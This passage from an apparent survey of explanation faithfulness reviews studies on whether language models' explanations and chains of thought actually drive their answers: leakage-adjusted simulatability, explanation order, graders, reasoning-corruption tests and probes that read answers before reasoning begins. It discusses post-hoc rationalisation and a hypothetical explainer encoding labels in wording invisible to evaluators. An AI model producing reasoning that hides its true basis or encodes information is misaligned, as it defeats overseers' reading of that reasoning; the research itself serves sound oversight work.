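where each term is 1 if the simulator is right with that information and 0 if it is wrong. The score averages the effects within the leaking and non-leaking groups, and then gives the two groups equal weight:

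LAS = ½ (average effect for non-leaking explanations + average effect for leaking explanations)

Suppose that 90 of 100 explanations leak. For these 90, the simulator is right 63 times from the input alone and 90 times with the explanation, an average effect of 0.30. For the other 10, it is right 7 times from the input alone and 5 times with the explanation, an average effect of −0.20. LAS is the mean of these two effects, 0.05, or 5 points. Without the adjustment, the effect would appear to be 25 points, because the simulator's total rises from 70 to 95.

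The adjustment also makes the score sensitive to a few examples. If the simulator got one more of the 10 non-leaking cases right, LAS would double to 10 points. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) raises the related concern that very frequent leakage may defeat the purpose of averaging over the two groups. This concern applies to e-SNLI, where nearly all human explanations leak.

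Hase and colleagues used LAS to compare four structures. In the two serial-task (ST) structures, one model writes explanations and a second model predicts from the input and the explanations. In the two multi-task (MT) structures, one model learns both tasks, and its predictions don't use the explanations. In the "RE" (reasoning) version of each, the explainer receives only the input, while in the "RA" (rationalizing) version it also receives an answer. ST-RA, which they introduced, writes an explanation for every possible answer, much as NILE does, and scores each answer together with its explanation.

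The table gives LAS in points, with 95% confidence intervals. The last row shows how much people's explanations helped the simulator predict people's labels.

| Explanations from | Explainer receives | CommonsenseQA | SNLI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ST-RA | Input and each possible answer | 10.32 ± 3.39 | 6.74 ± 4.53 |
| ST-RE | Input | 3.76 ± 1.83 | 0.55 ± 0.87 |
| MT-RA | Input and predicted answer | −1.31 ± 4.04 | 4.34 ± 4.12 |
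| MT-RE | Input | −7.07 ± 3.59 | −15.83 ± 1.81 |
| People | – | 14.73 ± 3.84 | 4.31 ± 1.97 |

On both datasets, each RA structure scored higher than its RE counterpart. Individual scores varied widely when Hase and colleagues retrained everything with other random seeds. MT-RE's score on SNLI went from −15.83 to −5.55 and −4.66, and MT-RA's on CommonsenseQA went from −1.31 to 0.32 and 6.33. But the RA structure scored higher than its counterpart in all 12 comparisons.

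There is weaker evidence that ST-RA's explanations are about as helpful as human ones. When Hase and colleagues replaced T5 with another language model, RoBERTa, the score for human explanations on SNLI dropped to −1.09 ± 2.69. ST-RA scored 4.74 ± 9.68, and that interval is too wide to tell whether its explanations helped.

Three of the authors took the simulator's place for 600 examples to check it against human judgement. Their results correlated fairly well with the simulator's on which explanations leaked (0.53), but only modestly on whether an explanation helped (0.29). Hase and colleagues also paid crowdworkers to rate explanations from 1 to 5. These ratings didn't follow LAS. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation revealed the answer.

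### Does the score favour explainers that receive the label?

To score well on LAS, an explanation must help the simulator predict the model's output, which an RA explainer has already been given. ST-RA's explainer works before the prediction, but only its explanation for the answer the model chooses is scored. RA explanations clearly reveal the label. On SNLI, a simulator given the input and the explanation predicted 99.97% of MT-RA's outputs and 99.84% of ST-RA's, compared with about 94% for the RE structures.

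LAS is meant to control for this, but it detects leakage only when the simulator can predict the label from the explanation alone. Suppose an explainer always began with a word from the premise for entailment and a word from the hypothesis for contradiction. Without the two sentences, the simulator couldn't identify which one the first word came from, so it would often predict the wrong label and the explanation would count as non-leaking. With the sentences, it could infer the label from the first word, and the explanation would appear very informative. Nothing in the paper suggests that ST-RA learned such a code, but a high LAS score can't rule it out.

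Part of the RA advantage is deserved, though. An explainer that doesn't receive the label may produce an explanation that supports a different answer from the one the model gives. Hase and colleagues found that MT-RE scored badly because its non-leaking explanations tended to mislead the simulator. They would mislead a user in the same way, so a useful score should penalize them.

Giving the explainer the label doesn't guarantee a good score either. On CommonsenseQA, MT-RA scored below ST-RE in two of the three training runs, even though its explainer received the predicted answer. Hase and colleagues also tried to improve the MT structures by rewarding explanations that helped a simulator and penalising those that revealed the answer on their own. With the more stable of their two training methods, this reduced MT-RA's leakage on CommonsenseQA from about 86% to 75%. But only one of the four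 changes in LAS was statistically significant, a rise for MT-RE on SNLI from −15.83 to −10.08.

LAS is therefore good evidence that RA explanations match the model's outputs better, but poor evidence that they describe how the model reached those outputs. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) uses a harder test with current language models. The observer sees the model's answer to one question, with or without the explanation, and predicts the model's answer to a similar question. Since the observer already knows the first answer, an explanation doesn't score higher by revealing it.

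### Do explanations discourage shortcuts?

Camburu and colleagues had also hoped that learning to explain would make models less reliant on shortcuts, such as words that often occur with one label. Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022) tested this in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* by training more than 700 models, some with human rationales and some without. The models were from the BART, T5 and GPT-2 families and had 140 to 774 million parameters.

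One of their tests used "hard" examples, in which the usual clues point to the wrong answer. In SNLI, for instance, "sleeping" often occurs in contradictions, so a pair that contains the word but has a different label may be hard. They also tested the models on two datasets that other researchers designed to expose shortcuts.

On SNLI, rationales tended to help BART and GPT-2 models when training data was scarce, and to hurt most models when there was more. Rationales raised the smaller BART model's score on hard pairs by 1.4 points with 1,000 training examples, but lowered it by 2.8 points with 100,000. Within each model family, rationales usually helped the larger model more or hurt it less. The results for T5 and for commonsense questions were mixed.

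The content of the rationales mattered too. With 1,000 SNLI examples, the larger BART model gained 2.04 points on hard pairs from the original rationales but lost 2.51 when Ross and colleagues shuffled them so that each went with the wrong pair. So having more text to learn from doesn't alone explain the benefit. On commonsense questions, rationales for why the right answer is right raised the same model's accuracy by 2.2 points, while rationales for why the other answers are wrong lowered it by 4.1. Cutting the rationales about wrong answers to a similar length didn't remove the loss.

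All the models that wrote rationales wrote the label first. Ross and colleagues chose this order because earlier research had found that it gave better results in models trained for a particular task. But a model trained this way could still predict "contradiction" because of the word "sleeping" and learn to write a suitable explanation afterwards. Their experiments don't show whether a model that had to predict from its explanation would rely less on such clues.

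## What changes when a prompted model writes its explanation before or after its answer?

Ross and colleagues trained all their self-explaining models to write the label before the explanation, so testing the other order would have required training new models. With a prompted language model, a researcher can reverse the order by editing the prompt.

A model writes from left to right, so its answer can depend on the explanation only if the explanation comes first, and even then it need not. Many current models write a long chain of thought before the response that the user sees. If a user tells such a model to answer before explaining, the answer can still depend on that earlier reasoning. The request for an explanation can also affect the answer in either order, because it is in the prompt.

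### The same prompt in both orders

*Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions* (Liang, Rippe and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders in two models that take images as well as text, Qwen-2.5-VL-7B (Qwen-VL below) and LLaVA-1.5-7B. Both have about 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The prompts asked for a short explanation and an answer, without any other reasoning, and differed only in which came first.

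The experiments used three datasets. A-OKVQA asks questions about photographs that require general knowledge, such as what people are celebrating with a cake that has "30" on it. e-SNLI-VE is a version of e-SNLI that replaces the text premise with an image. Winoground tests whether a model can match two images with two captions that contain the same words in a different order.

The table gives F1 scores, in per cent, on e-SNLI-VE before and after further training on explanations. For a label such as "contradiction", F1 combines the share of true contradictions that the model found with the share of its "contradiction" answers that were right.

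| Model and label | Untuned, explanation first | Untuned, answer first | Tuned, explanation first | Tuned, answer first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-VL, entailment | 81.3 | 81.7 | 83.4 | 87.1 |
| Qwen-VL, neutral | 55.1 | 54.1 | 71.0 | 73.5 |
| Qwen-VL, contradiction | 79.2 | 52.1 | 87.4 | 88.4 |
| LLaVA, entailment | 63.3 | 67.2 | 80.5 | 83.4 |
| LLaVA, neutral | 14.2 | 11.4 | 67.6 | 72.6 |
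| LLaVA, contradiction | 62.4 | 75.6 | 83.5 | 86.4 |

Explaining first raised the untuned Qwen-VL's score on contradictions by 27 points, but lowered LLaVA's by 13. For the other two labels, the order changed the untuned models' scores by less than four points.

Some of the differences may come from formatting. Liang and colleagues extracted the answers with a program, and explanation-first responses more often broke the expected format. For example, Qwen-VL sometimes answered "None of the options provided" or wrote out a caption instead of giving its label. Such errors lower the explanation-first scores, so they could explain part of LLaVA's loss but not Qwen-VL's large gain on contradictions.

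On A-OKVQA, the order of explanation and answer changed scores by at most 1.6 points on the 1,075 easier questions. On the hard ones, the untuned Qwen-VL scored 80.0% when it explained first and 75.7% when it answered first, while LLaVA scored 65.7% when it explained first and 75.7% when it answered first. Liang and colleagues see a clearer effect of order on the hard questions, but there were only 70 of them, so the differences are three questions for Qwen-VL and seven for LLaVA.

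The most dramatic swings were on Winoground. In two of its tasks, the model receives one caption and has to choose between two images. These are the untuned Qwen-VL's accuracies in per cent, on 200 questions per task:

| Correct choice | Explanation first | Answer first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First image | 71.5 | 42.5 |
| Second image | 55.5 | 82.5 |
| Average | 63.5 | 62.5 |

Qwen-VL favoured the second image when it answered before explaining, but the first image when it explained before answering. Explaining first therefore seems to help greatly in one task and hurt greatly in the other. The averages across the two tasks are almost the same, so the order probably didn't affect how well Qwen-VL matched captions with images. In the two tasks where the model chooses a caption for an image, the averages were also close, at 79% for explaining first and 82% for answering first.

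LLaVA chose the first image almost every time, whether it explained before or after answering. It was right about 95% of the time when the first image was correct and 0.8% of the time when the second was. When it explained before choosing a caption, its accuracy averaged 26.5% over the two tasks. A model that always named the same caption would average 50%, so many of LLaVA's responses were probably unreadable.

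Liang and colleagues trained the tuned models on each example in both orders, with the same explanation each time. People wrote the explanations for A-OKVQA, and Qwen-VL wrote those for the other datasets after being given the correct answers. On e-SNLI-VE, the tuned models scored 1 to 5 points higher on every label when they answered first.

This small advantage may come from the mismatch between training and use that Jang and Lukasiewicz found in smaller models, because the training explanations here also supported the correct label. Liang and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

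### Should a faithful explanation leave the answer unchanged?

Liang and colleagues also use order as a test of faithfulness. They argue that if explanations reflect the model's real reasoning, the order should make little difference to its answers. Their consistency score is the share of examples on which the two orders give the same answer:

consistency = (1/N) · Σ 1[answer when answering first = answer when explaining first]

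They take large differences between the two orders as a sign that the explanations didn't cause the model's decisions. But if writing an explanation first changes the answer, that is some evidence that the answer does depend on the explanation.

Suppose a model has to multiply 37 by 48. When it answers immediately, it guesses 1,726. When it explains first, it writes that 37 × 50 is 1,850, subtracts 74 and answers 1,776. If it computed the answer from those steps, they faithfully describe how it reached the answer. The consistency score still counts this example against the model because the written steps corrected its first guess.

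The opposite error is also possible. When the second image was correct, LLaVA's answers scored 98.7% for consistency because it chose the first image in both orders. Its explanations evidently had little effect on this bias, despite the high score. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that these answers were "stable but consistently biased", which is hard to reconcile with using stability as evidence of faithfulness.

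Their premise is more reasonable when the model can finish reasoning internally before it writes anything. An explanation that accurately reports this reasoning should then support the same answer whether it comes before or after that answer. But agreement wouldn't show that the explanation was accurate, because the model could give the same answer both times for a reason it never mentions.

One of their examples asks what some orange vehicles at an airport are for. The untuned LLaVA chose the official answer, "air traffic", when it answered first. When it explained first, it wrote that the vehicles were probably shuttles or trucks for passengers or luggage, and then chose "shuttle". That answer was wrong, but it fits the explanation and may well have followed from it. After tuning, LLaVA chose "air traffic" in both orders, which improved consistency on this question. However, its answer-first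 explanation described the vehicles as passenger shuttles, which now supported a different answer.

Tuning raised consistency on e-SNLI-VE for both models and all three labels. Much of the increase could reflect better accuracy. If a model is right 90% of the time in each order, its two answers must agree on at least 80% of the examples, whether or not it uses the explanations.

### Quoting the evidence first

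Explanations can also be quotations from the input. In *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning*, Elbakian and Carton (2025) asked GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro to label documents and quote the supporting passages, in either order. Each prompt included four or six solved examples. The table gives label accuracy in per cent on samples of 300 items per dataset.

| Dataset and task | GPT-4, label first | GPT-4, quotes first | Gemini, label first | Gemini, quotes first |
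| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 89.7 | 86.1 | 88.5 | 87.4 |
| SciFact (scientific claims) | 87.0 | 83.3 | 83.7 | 84.1 |
| WikiAttack (personal attacks) | 79.0 | 74.3 | 72.8 | 69.0 |
| Evidence Inference (medical trials) | 87.0 | 88.8 | 83.9 | 83.1 |
| HealthFC (health claims) | 83.5 | 78.3 | 80.9 | 81.9 |

Elbakian and Carton report significant differences for GPT-4 on MultiRC, SciFact and HealthFC, all in favour of giving the label first. They report no significant differences for Gemini, and summarise their findings overall by saying that order doesn't matter.

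These differences of four or five points are not very reliable. Both models generated text partly at random, and the solved examples varied from item to item, so a rerun would probably have changed some answers. The accuracies for quoting first also exclude documents for which the model returned no valid quotation. This excluded 40% of the documents for GPT-4 on Evidence Inference, so the small advantage there may reflect which documents remained.

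On HealthFC, GPT-4 chose the right label 73.3% of the time when the prompt asked for no evidence, 78.3% when it quoted evidence before giving the label, and 83.5% when it quoted evidence afterwards. Quotations written after the label can't have improved it. The solved examples in the prompt are a more likely cause, because they included evidence that could have shown GPT-4 what kind of passage justified each label. An experimenter who compared only the no-evidence and quotes-first prompts might wrongly credit the whole gain to the model's own quotations.

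Answering first can also determine what the explanation contains. For one SciFact item, GPT-4 had to judge whether a paper supports the claim that gene expression hardly varies between genetically identical cells. It first answered that the paper had no information about this, so it had to return an empty list of quotations. But one sentence in the paper stated that such cells can look or behave very differently. When given this sentence, GPT-4 correctly answered that the paper contradicted the claim.

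Elbakian and Carton focus more on whether readers can use bad quotations to spot a wrong label than on whether the quotations caused the label. When GPT-4 quoted before labeling on SciFact, its quotations had an average overlap (F1) with the human evidence of 0.76 when its label was right and 0.11 when it was wrong. On HealthFC, the averages were much closer, at 0.37 and 0.29.

Part of this link is automatic. In WikiAttack, for example, people marked evidence only in comments that contained an attack. If a model wrongly calls a harmless comment an attack and quotes some of it, both the label and the quotation count as wrong, whichever the model wrote first. The quotation could still help a moderator notice the mistake, since the quoted words aren't an attack.

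### Does the order affect faithfulness?

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks*, tested explanations that 62 models wrote before and after their answers. The models had between 500 million and 72 billion parameters, and the tasks were e-SNLI and two tests of common sense. For each dataset, the researchers tested 20,000 changes to the inputs, each inserting one random adjective or adverb. They recorded whether each insertion changed the prediction and whether the new explanation mentioned the inserted word.

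An earlier test counted only how often explanations mentioned words that had changed the prediction. A model could get a perfect score on it by repeating the whole input in every explanation. Siegel and colleagues instead measure the correlation between two yes-or-no variables:

phi-CCT = correlation(explanation mentions the word, word changed the prediction)

Suppose inserting a word changes the prediction in 10 of 100 cases, and the explanation mentions the inserted word in 6 of those 10 cases and in 18 of the other 90. The correlation between prediction changes and mentions is about 0.28. If the explanation mentioned the word in only 2 of the 10 cases, the mention rate would be 20% in both groups and the correlation would be zero.

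One task was to identify which of two sentences violates common sense. A model correctly rejected "He opened the bottle to read it" in favour of "He opened the book to read it". When the researchers changed "book" to "tenth book", the model rejected the sentence about the book instead. Its explanation, "Bottles do not contain written content that can be read", supports the model's original answer and doesn't mention "tenth", the word that changed it.

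Larger models generally got higher phi-CCT scores, but Siegel and colleagues are cautious about the reason because models that merely imitated human explanations often scored about as well as models trained to follow instructions. People and models may rely on the same words in these tasks, so a model could mention the right words by imitating people, without access to its own decision process.

Their overall comparison of the models averages over the two orders, so it doesn't show which order is more faithful. They do report that predictions tended to be more confident when models explained first, and that fewer insertions then had a moderate effect on the probabilities. We would expect this if the answer depends on the explanation. Once a model has written that bottles can't be read, little doubt remains about which sentence to reject. But an explanation that only announced the answer would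 have the same effect.

The same phi-CCT score can also mean different things in the two orders. If the answer comes first, a mention of the inserted word can only reflect an influence the word has already had. If the explanation comes first, mentioning the word may itself change the answer. For example, a model might write a sentence about the word "tenth" and then choose its answer because of that sentence. A high correlation could then come from the explanation's effect on the answer rather than from an accurate report of the word's influence.

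### Predicting the model's next answer

In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) measured how much explanations help an observer predict a model's behaviour. They asked three models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, questions about Wikipedia passages. The observer, another language model called GPT-5-mini, received the passage, a question and the model's answer, then predicted the same model's answer to a different question about that passage. It made these predictions with and without an explanation of the original answer.

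The table gives the improvement in the share of answers that the observer predicted exactly, in percentage points, over 1,204 pairs of questions.

| Model | Explanation after the answer | Step-by-step reasoning before it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.2 | 24.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.8 | 18.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.5 | 22.3 |

The gap is large, and the pattern was similar for Llama's explanations when DeepSeek-R1 replaced the original observer. But the prompts differed in more than order, since one asked for a concise justification after the answer and the other asked for step-by-step reasoning before it. The reasoning may have helped because it contained more information about the passage. To separate the effect of order from the effect of detail, the researchers would have had to request equally detailed explanations in both positions.

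In another of their experiments, they gave the observer one model's reasoning and asked it to predict a different model's answers. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of the other two models' answers by 18.2 points on average, compared with 24.0 for Llama's own answers. Most of the benefit therefore wasn't specific to how Llama made its decisions, which suggests that much of it came from information about the passage.

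In one case, the follow-up question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The model wrote in its reasoning that the passage mentioned only an Office of Western Medicine, and the observer correctly changed its prediction from a date to "no answer". The reasoning helped because it pointed out a fact about the passage that any competent reader could use, so it would have helped just as much if it had come after the answer.

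### Graders that score before they explain

Researchers often use language models to grade other models' output. A common prompt asks the grader to analyse a response before scoring it, on the assumption that the analysis will make the score more accurate.

*On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) used the language model OLMo2-32B-IT to rate texts from 0, for an unwanted result, to 2, for a desirable one. The original prompts asked for an explanation and then a score. The model's ratings agreed better with human ratings when the prompts asked for the score first.

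Scoring first also let the researchers stop the grader as soon as it had written the number, since they never used the explanations. This cut the output from about 150 tokens (words or pieces of words) per judgement to 10, which added up over hundreds of thousands of judgements.

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) gives more support to explaining first. Its graders normally wrote a detailed explanation before their verdict, but in a follow-up experiment they were told to give only the verdict. Most graders then became less consistent on easy comparisons. On hard ones, weaker graders often became much less consistent (Qwen3-30B's consistency worsened by 52%), while a few of the strongest, such as DeepSeek-V3, stayed stable or improved slightly.

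These findings don't necessarily conflict. The 2025 experiment removed the explanation instead of moving it, and it measured whether a grader's judgments were consistent with each other. For example, a grader that scores one answer higher than another should also pick that answer when comparing the two directly. The 2026 comparison measured agreement with people. A grader whose analysis always praised long answers could be consistent and still disagree with human judges.

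A developer can choose between the orders by having people rate a sample of the responses and checking which order produces ratings closer to theirs. The order also matters to somebody who wants to contest a grade, as it did to the caseworker who disputed a rejection. If a grader criticises an essay's use of evidence only after scoring it, refuting the criticism gives no reason to think that the score would have been higher without it.

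### What reversing the order can establish

Average accuracy can hide the effect of explaining first, so researchers also need to compare individual answers. When Qwen-VL chose between two images, its average accuracy differed by only one point between explaining first and answering first, but its answers differed on about 31% of the questions.

Even then, some answers may change by chance if the model chooses its words at random. Running the same prompt twice in the same order would show how many changes to expect. Siegel and colleagues avoided this problem by having the model always choose the most probable next word.

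If more answers change under the new order than chance would produce, the cause might be the reasons in the explanation, but it might also be the extra text, a different output format or a new bias toward the first option. If the answers stay the same, the model may not have used the explanation, or the explanation may have supported the answer it would have given anyway.

Qwen-VL's answer to the question about the orange vehicles shows why reversing the order can't separate these last two possibilities. The model answered "shuttle" in both orders, and each time its explanation described the vehicles as carrying equipment or people. To test whether the answer depended on that description, a researcher would have to keep the explanation first but change it to say that the vehicles guide planes. If Qwen-VL still answered "shuttle", it probably wasn't using the explanation.

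## Does a language model's answer depend on the reasoning it writes first?

Researchers test whether an answer depends on the reasoning before it by changing the reasoning, keeping the question the same and checking whether the answer changes. They have cut the reasoning short, replaced it with meaningless text and added errors to it. These tests can give conflicting results for the same model on the same questions, and the results depend heavily on how much help the model needs with the task.

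### Cutting reasoning short and inserting errors

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) devised four tests of this kind in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They used a 175-billion-parameter model and eight multiple-choice datasets. The model wrote 100 chains of thought for each question, most of them three to six sentences long.

In one question, 30% of "Huhulians" own a TV, and 24% of those owners have at least four TVs. The model had to choose the percentage of all Huhulians who have at least four. It worked out that 24% of 30% is 7.2% and chose that option.

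In the first test, Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning off after each sentence in turn and made the model answer at once. In the second, another model rewrote one sentence so that it contained a mistake, and the original model continued from there. When the mistaken sentence about the Huhulians gave 20% instead of 24%, the model went on to calculate 6%. That wasn't one of the options, so it chose 4.67%. (Lanham and colleagues say that the model often picks the nearest option in such cases and give this as an example, but 7.2% is slightly nearer.)

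The table gives a score between 0 and 1 for each test. The score is roughly how often the answer differed from the original, averaged over all the places where the reasoning was cut or changed. The last two columns give accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | Cut short | Mistake inserted | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 | 43 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 | 43 |
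| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68 | 71 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71 | 66 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59 | 63 |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82 | 84 |
| ARC Challenge (science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88 | 90 |
| ARC Easy (science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 | 96 |

The model's answers depended most on its reasoning where it did worst without reasoning. On AQuA, reasoning changed more than 60% of the answers the model would have given immediately. On the three science datasets, reasoning changed fewer than 10%, because the model could already answer most of the questions.

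The gain in accuracy is a poor measure of dependence, though. Reasoning improved accuracy on LogiQA by only one point, yet LogiQA has the second-highest score on both tests. The reasoning must have changed many answers, correcting about as many as it made wrong.

An answer that stays the same after an inserted mistake is also hard to interpret. The model might have ignored the reasoning, or it might have corrected the mistake in the sentences it wrote afterward and answered from the corrected version. Cutting the reasoning short avoids this problem, but it shows only how the model answers with less reasoning, not with different reasoning.

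The other two tests check whether reasoning helps for some reason other than its content. The model might benefit just from having more text to process before it answers. Lanham and colleagues replaced the reasoning with strings of dots of various lengths, and accuracy didn't improve. The useful information might instead be in the exact wording, as it was in the selections of words that encoded a label. To test this, they had a different model reword the reasoning without seeing the question. Accuracy stayed about the same on almost all the datasets, so the model probably wasn't relying on a code in the wording. These results may not hold for other models. Later researchers found that a model could solve some algorithmic tasks with filler in place of its reasoning.

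Lanham and colleagues also measured how often reasoning changed the answers of models of different sizes. On seven of the eight datasets, it changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answers more often than a 175-billion-parameter model's. On addition problems, answers depended less on the reasoning as models got larger and as the sums got easier. Lanham and colleagues suggest choosing a less capable model when faithful reasoning is important. But a less capable model also makes more mistakes, and results on questions that are easy for a large model are little evidence of how it handles questions it can't answer without reasoning first.

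*The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) applies all four tests across languages and concludes that chains of thought are more faithful in languages with fewer resources. This would fit the earlier pattern if models find questions in those languages harder to answer directly.

### Chain, common cause or full connection

In *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) changed the prompt as well as the reasoning. To corrupt the reasoning, they replaced its numbers with random ones or negated the last third of its statements. To change the prompt, they reworded the instructions or added a suggestion such as "I think the correct answer is" followed by a wrong answer. They kept the reasoning fixed when they changed the prompt, so any effect on the answer could not have come through the written steps.

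They classified each combination of model and task by which changes had a statistically significant effect on accuracy:

| Structure | Changing the reasoning has an effect | Changing the prompt has an effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Causal chain | Yes | No |
| Common cause | No | Yes |
| Full connection | Yes | Yes |
| Isolation | No | No |

Bao and colleagues regard the causal chain, prompt → reasoning → answer, as the ideal. In the common-cause structure, the prompt affects both the reasoning and the answer, but the reasoning doesn't affect the answer. They describe a model with this structure as explaining rather than reasoning. The next table gives some of their accuracy results for GPT-3.5, in per cent.

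| Task | Unchanged | Reasoning corrupted | Wrong answer suggested | Structure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Addition | 78.2 | 76.4 | 22.8 | Common cause |
| Multiplication | 45.4 | 0.0 | 41.2 | Full connection |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 74.2 | 1.8 | 74.6 | Causal chain |
| ProofWriter (logic) | 52.0 | 42.7 | 50.3 | Full connection |
| FOLIO (logic) | 58.8 | 49.5 | 56.3 | Causal chain |
| LogiQA (logic) | 48.0 | 44.0 | 43.3 | Full connection |

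On addition, corrupting the written steps made almost no difference, and supplying correct steps didn't help either. A wrong suggestion in the prompt, however, cut accuracy by 55 points even though the steps stayed the same. In the unaltered responses, more than 60% of the incorrect chains of thought for addition led to correct answers. On the word problems the opposite happened, with the answers following the written steps and ignoring the suggestion. (For multiplication, the suggestion had a significant effect only when Bao and colleagues supplied correct reasoning.)

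Across four models and six tasks, they found 4 causal chains, 5 common causes, 10 full connections and 5 cases of isolation. GPT-4 was much more accurate than GPT-3.5 but did not have more causal chains. Adding two worked examples to GPT-3.5's prompt roughly halved the average effect of changing the prompt and slightly increased the effect of changing the reasoning.

These labels are easy to overinterpret, because Bao and colleagues never changed the question itself. A "causal chain" therefore means only that rewording and a bad suggestion did not change the answer. The model could still have used the question directly when answering, which the diagram seems to rule out.

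The tests also measure only net changes in accuracy. If corrupted reasoning turned 40 right answers into wrong ones and 40 wrong answers into right ones, the test would show no effect, although at least 80 answers had changed. Statistical significance also depends partly on the number of questions. Suggesting a wrong answer lowered accuracy by 1.7 points on 600 ProofWriter questions, which was significant, and by 2.5 points on 204 FOLIO questions, which wasn't. GPT-3.5 might not have received the "causal chain" label on FOLIO if the dataset had been larger.

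When corrupting the reasoning changes the model's answer, the model may simply be copying. Lanham and colleagues observe that a chain of thought almost always states the final answer near its end. If the test changes that answer along with the other numbers, a model that only copies the last line will change its answer too, so the test can't show that the model used the earlier steps.

### A reasoning model with two texts

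Some current models write two texts before the answer, a long "thinking" text and then a shorter set of steps for the user. In *Correlation or Causation*, Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025) extended the method to one such model, DeepSeek-R1, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. They randomised each text while keeping the other fixed. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

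| Task | Unchanged | Thinking randomised | Steps randomised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Addition | 99.6 | 99.4 | 27.8 |
| Multiplication | 99.0 | 98.8 | 65.2 |
| Math500 | 96.2 | 95.6 | 85.8 |
| ProofWriter | 89.3 | 88.7 | 79.3 |
| FOLIO | 79.9 | 78.4 | 63.7 |
| LogiQA | 80.7 | 80.6 | 74.0 |

Randomising R1's steps had a significant effect on all six tasks, but randomising its thinking had no significant effect on any of them. Fu and colleagues classify R1 as a causal chain on five tasks and as a full connection on addition. On addition, a wrong suggestion lowered accuracy by 1.8 points.

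The thinking could still have influenced the answer by producing the steps (thinking → steps → answer), because this test kept the correct steps that R1 had originally written. To measure the whole effect of the thinking, Fu and colleagues would have had to randomise the thinking and let R1 write new steps from it.

The results for addition show that a task's difficulty alone doesn't determine how much a model's answer depends on its written reasoning. R1 made almost no errors on addition, yet randomising the steps lowered its accuracy more than on any other task. GPT-4 was equally good at addition, but corrupting its reasoning lowered its accuracy by only 0.4 points. The two models' training may explain the difference.

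The labels are also unstable across the two studies, which share three authors and use much the same method. Bao and colleagues classified GPT-4 as a causal chain on word problems and as a full connection on ProofWriter. Fu and colleagues classified it as isolation on word problems and as a causal chain on ProofWriter.

### Reading the answer before the reasoning starts

All these tests work on text, but *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, by Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, looks inside the network for the answer the model will give. It uses five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters and four sets of yes-or-no questions. One set asks whether a sentence contains an anachronism, such as a man speaking into his iPhone during the bombardment of Iwo Jima. The others ask whether a sentence about sports is plausible, whether an action is socially appropriate and whether a conclusion follows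 from some premises.

At each word, a language model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers. Cox and colleagues recorded this list just before the model began its reasoning. They averaged the lists from questions the model later answered "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted the "no" average from the "yes" average. The difference is a direction in the space of possible lists, which serves as a "probe". The more closely the model's list for a new question points in that direction, the more strongly the probe predicts that the model will answer "yes".

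They measured the predictions by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen "no" case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For each model and task, they then took 50 correct answers and counted how many changed when they replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis or with similar reasoning that implied the opposite answer. The table gives the range over the five models.

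| Task | AUC before reasoning | Answers changed, reasoning removed (%) | Answers changed, reasoning falsified (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 2–14 | 52–78 |
| Social judgements | 0.99–1.00 | 0–2 | 10–38 |
| Sports | 0.81–0.96 | 10–52 | 16–54 |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | 0–20 | 18–40 |

The AUC was above 0.9 for most combinations of model and task. It was lowest for logical deduction, where reasoning generally helped accuracy most. Removing the reasoning changed at most 20% of the answers in 18 of the 20 combinations, and the two exceptions were both on sports questions.

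On anachronisms, the probes were almost perfect and the models rarely needed their reasoning, but they usually switched to a wrong answer when given false reasoning. For the largest Qwen model, removing the reasoning changed 6% of the answers and falsifying it changed 78%. So a model can have an answer available before it writes anything and still change that answer to follow the text. These answers depended on the reasoning by the definition used for the three machines, even though the models would usually have reached them without it.

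The low AUC for logical deduction is harder to interpret, because removing the reasoning still changed few answers there. The models could often reach the same answer without it. They may have settled on that answer after the point the probe measured, or the network may have represented it in a form that a single direction doesn't capture. A weak probe result is therefore poor evidence that no early answer exists.

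### Pushing the model towards the other answer

Cox and colleagues tested whether the direction affects the answer by steering the model, which means adding a multiple of the direction to the model's internal numbers at every word it wrote. For example, they steered a model towards "yes" on questions where it had correctly answered "no". Steering along the probe's direction changed more answers than steering by the same amount in random directions, especially in the two biggest models.

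Steering also changed some of the reasoning. One model had correctly called a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi implausible. Under steering, it wrote "Lionel Messi is a basketball player" and then called the sentence plausible. In other cases the premises stayed true but the conclusion didn't follow from them. One model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall, then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest.

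These two patterns are less common than the examples suggest. Another language model, GPT-5-mini, judged a random sample of 200 responses in which steering had produced a wrong answer. It judged that 47 had false premises but a conclusion that followed from them, 40 had true premises but a conclusion that didn't follow, and 108 had both faults. Those 108 could just mean that steering had damaged the steered model's ability to reason.

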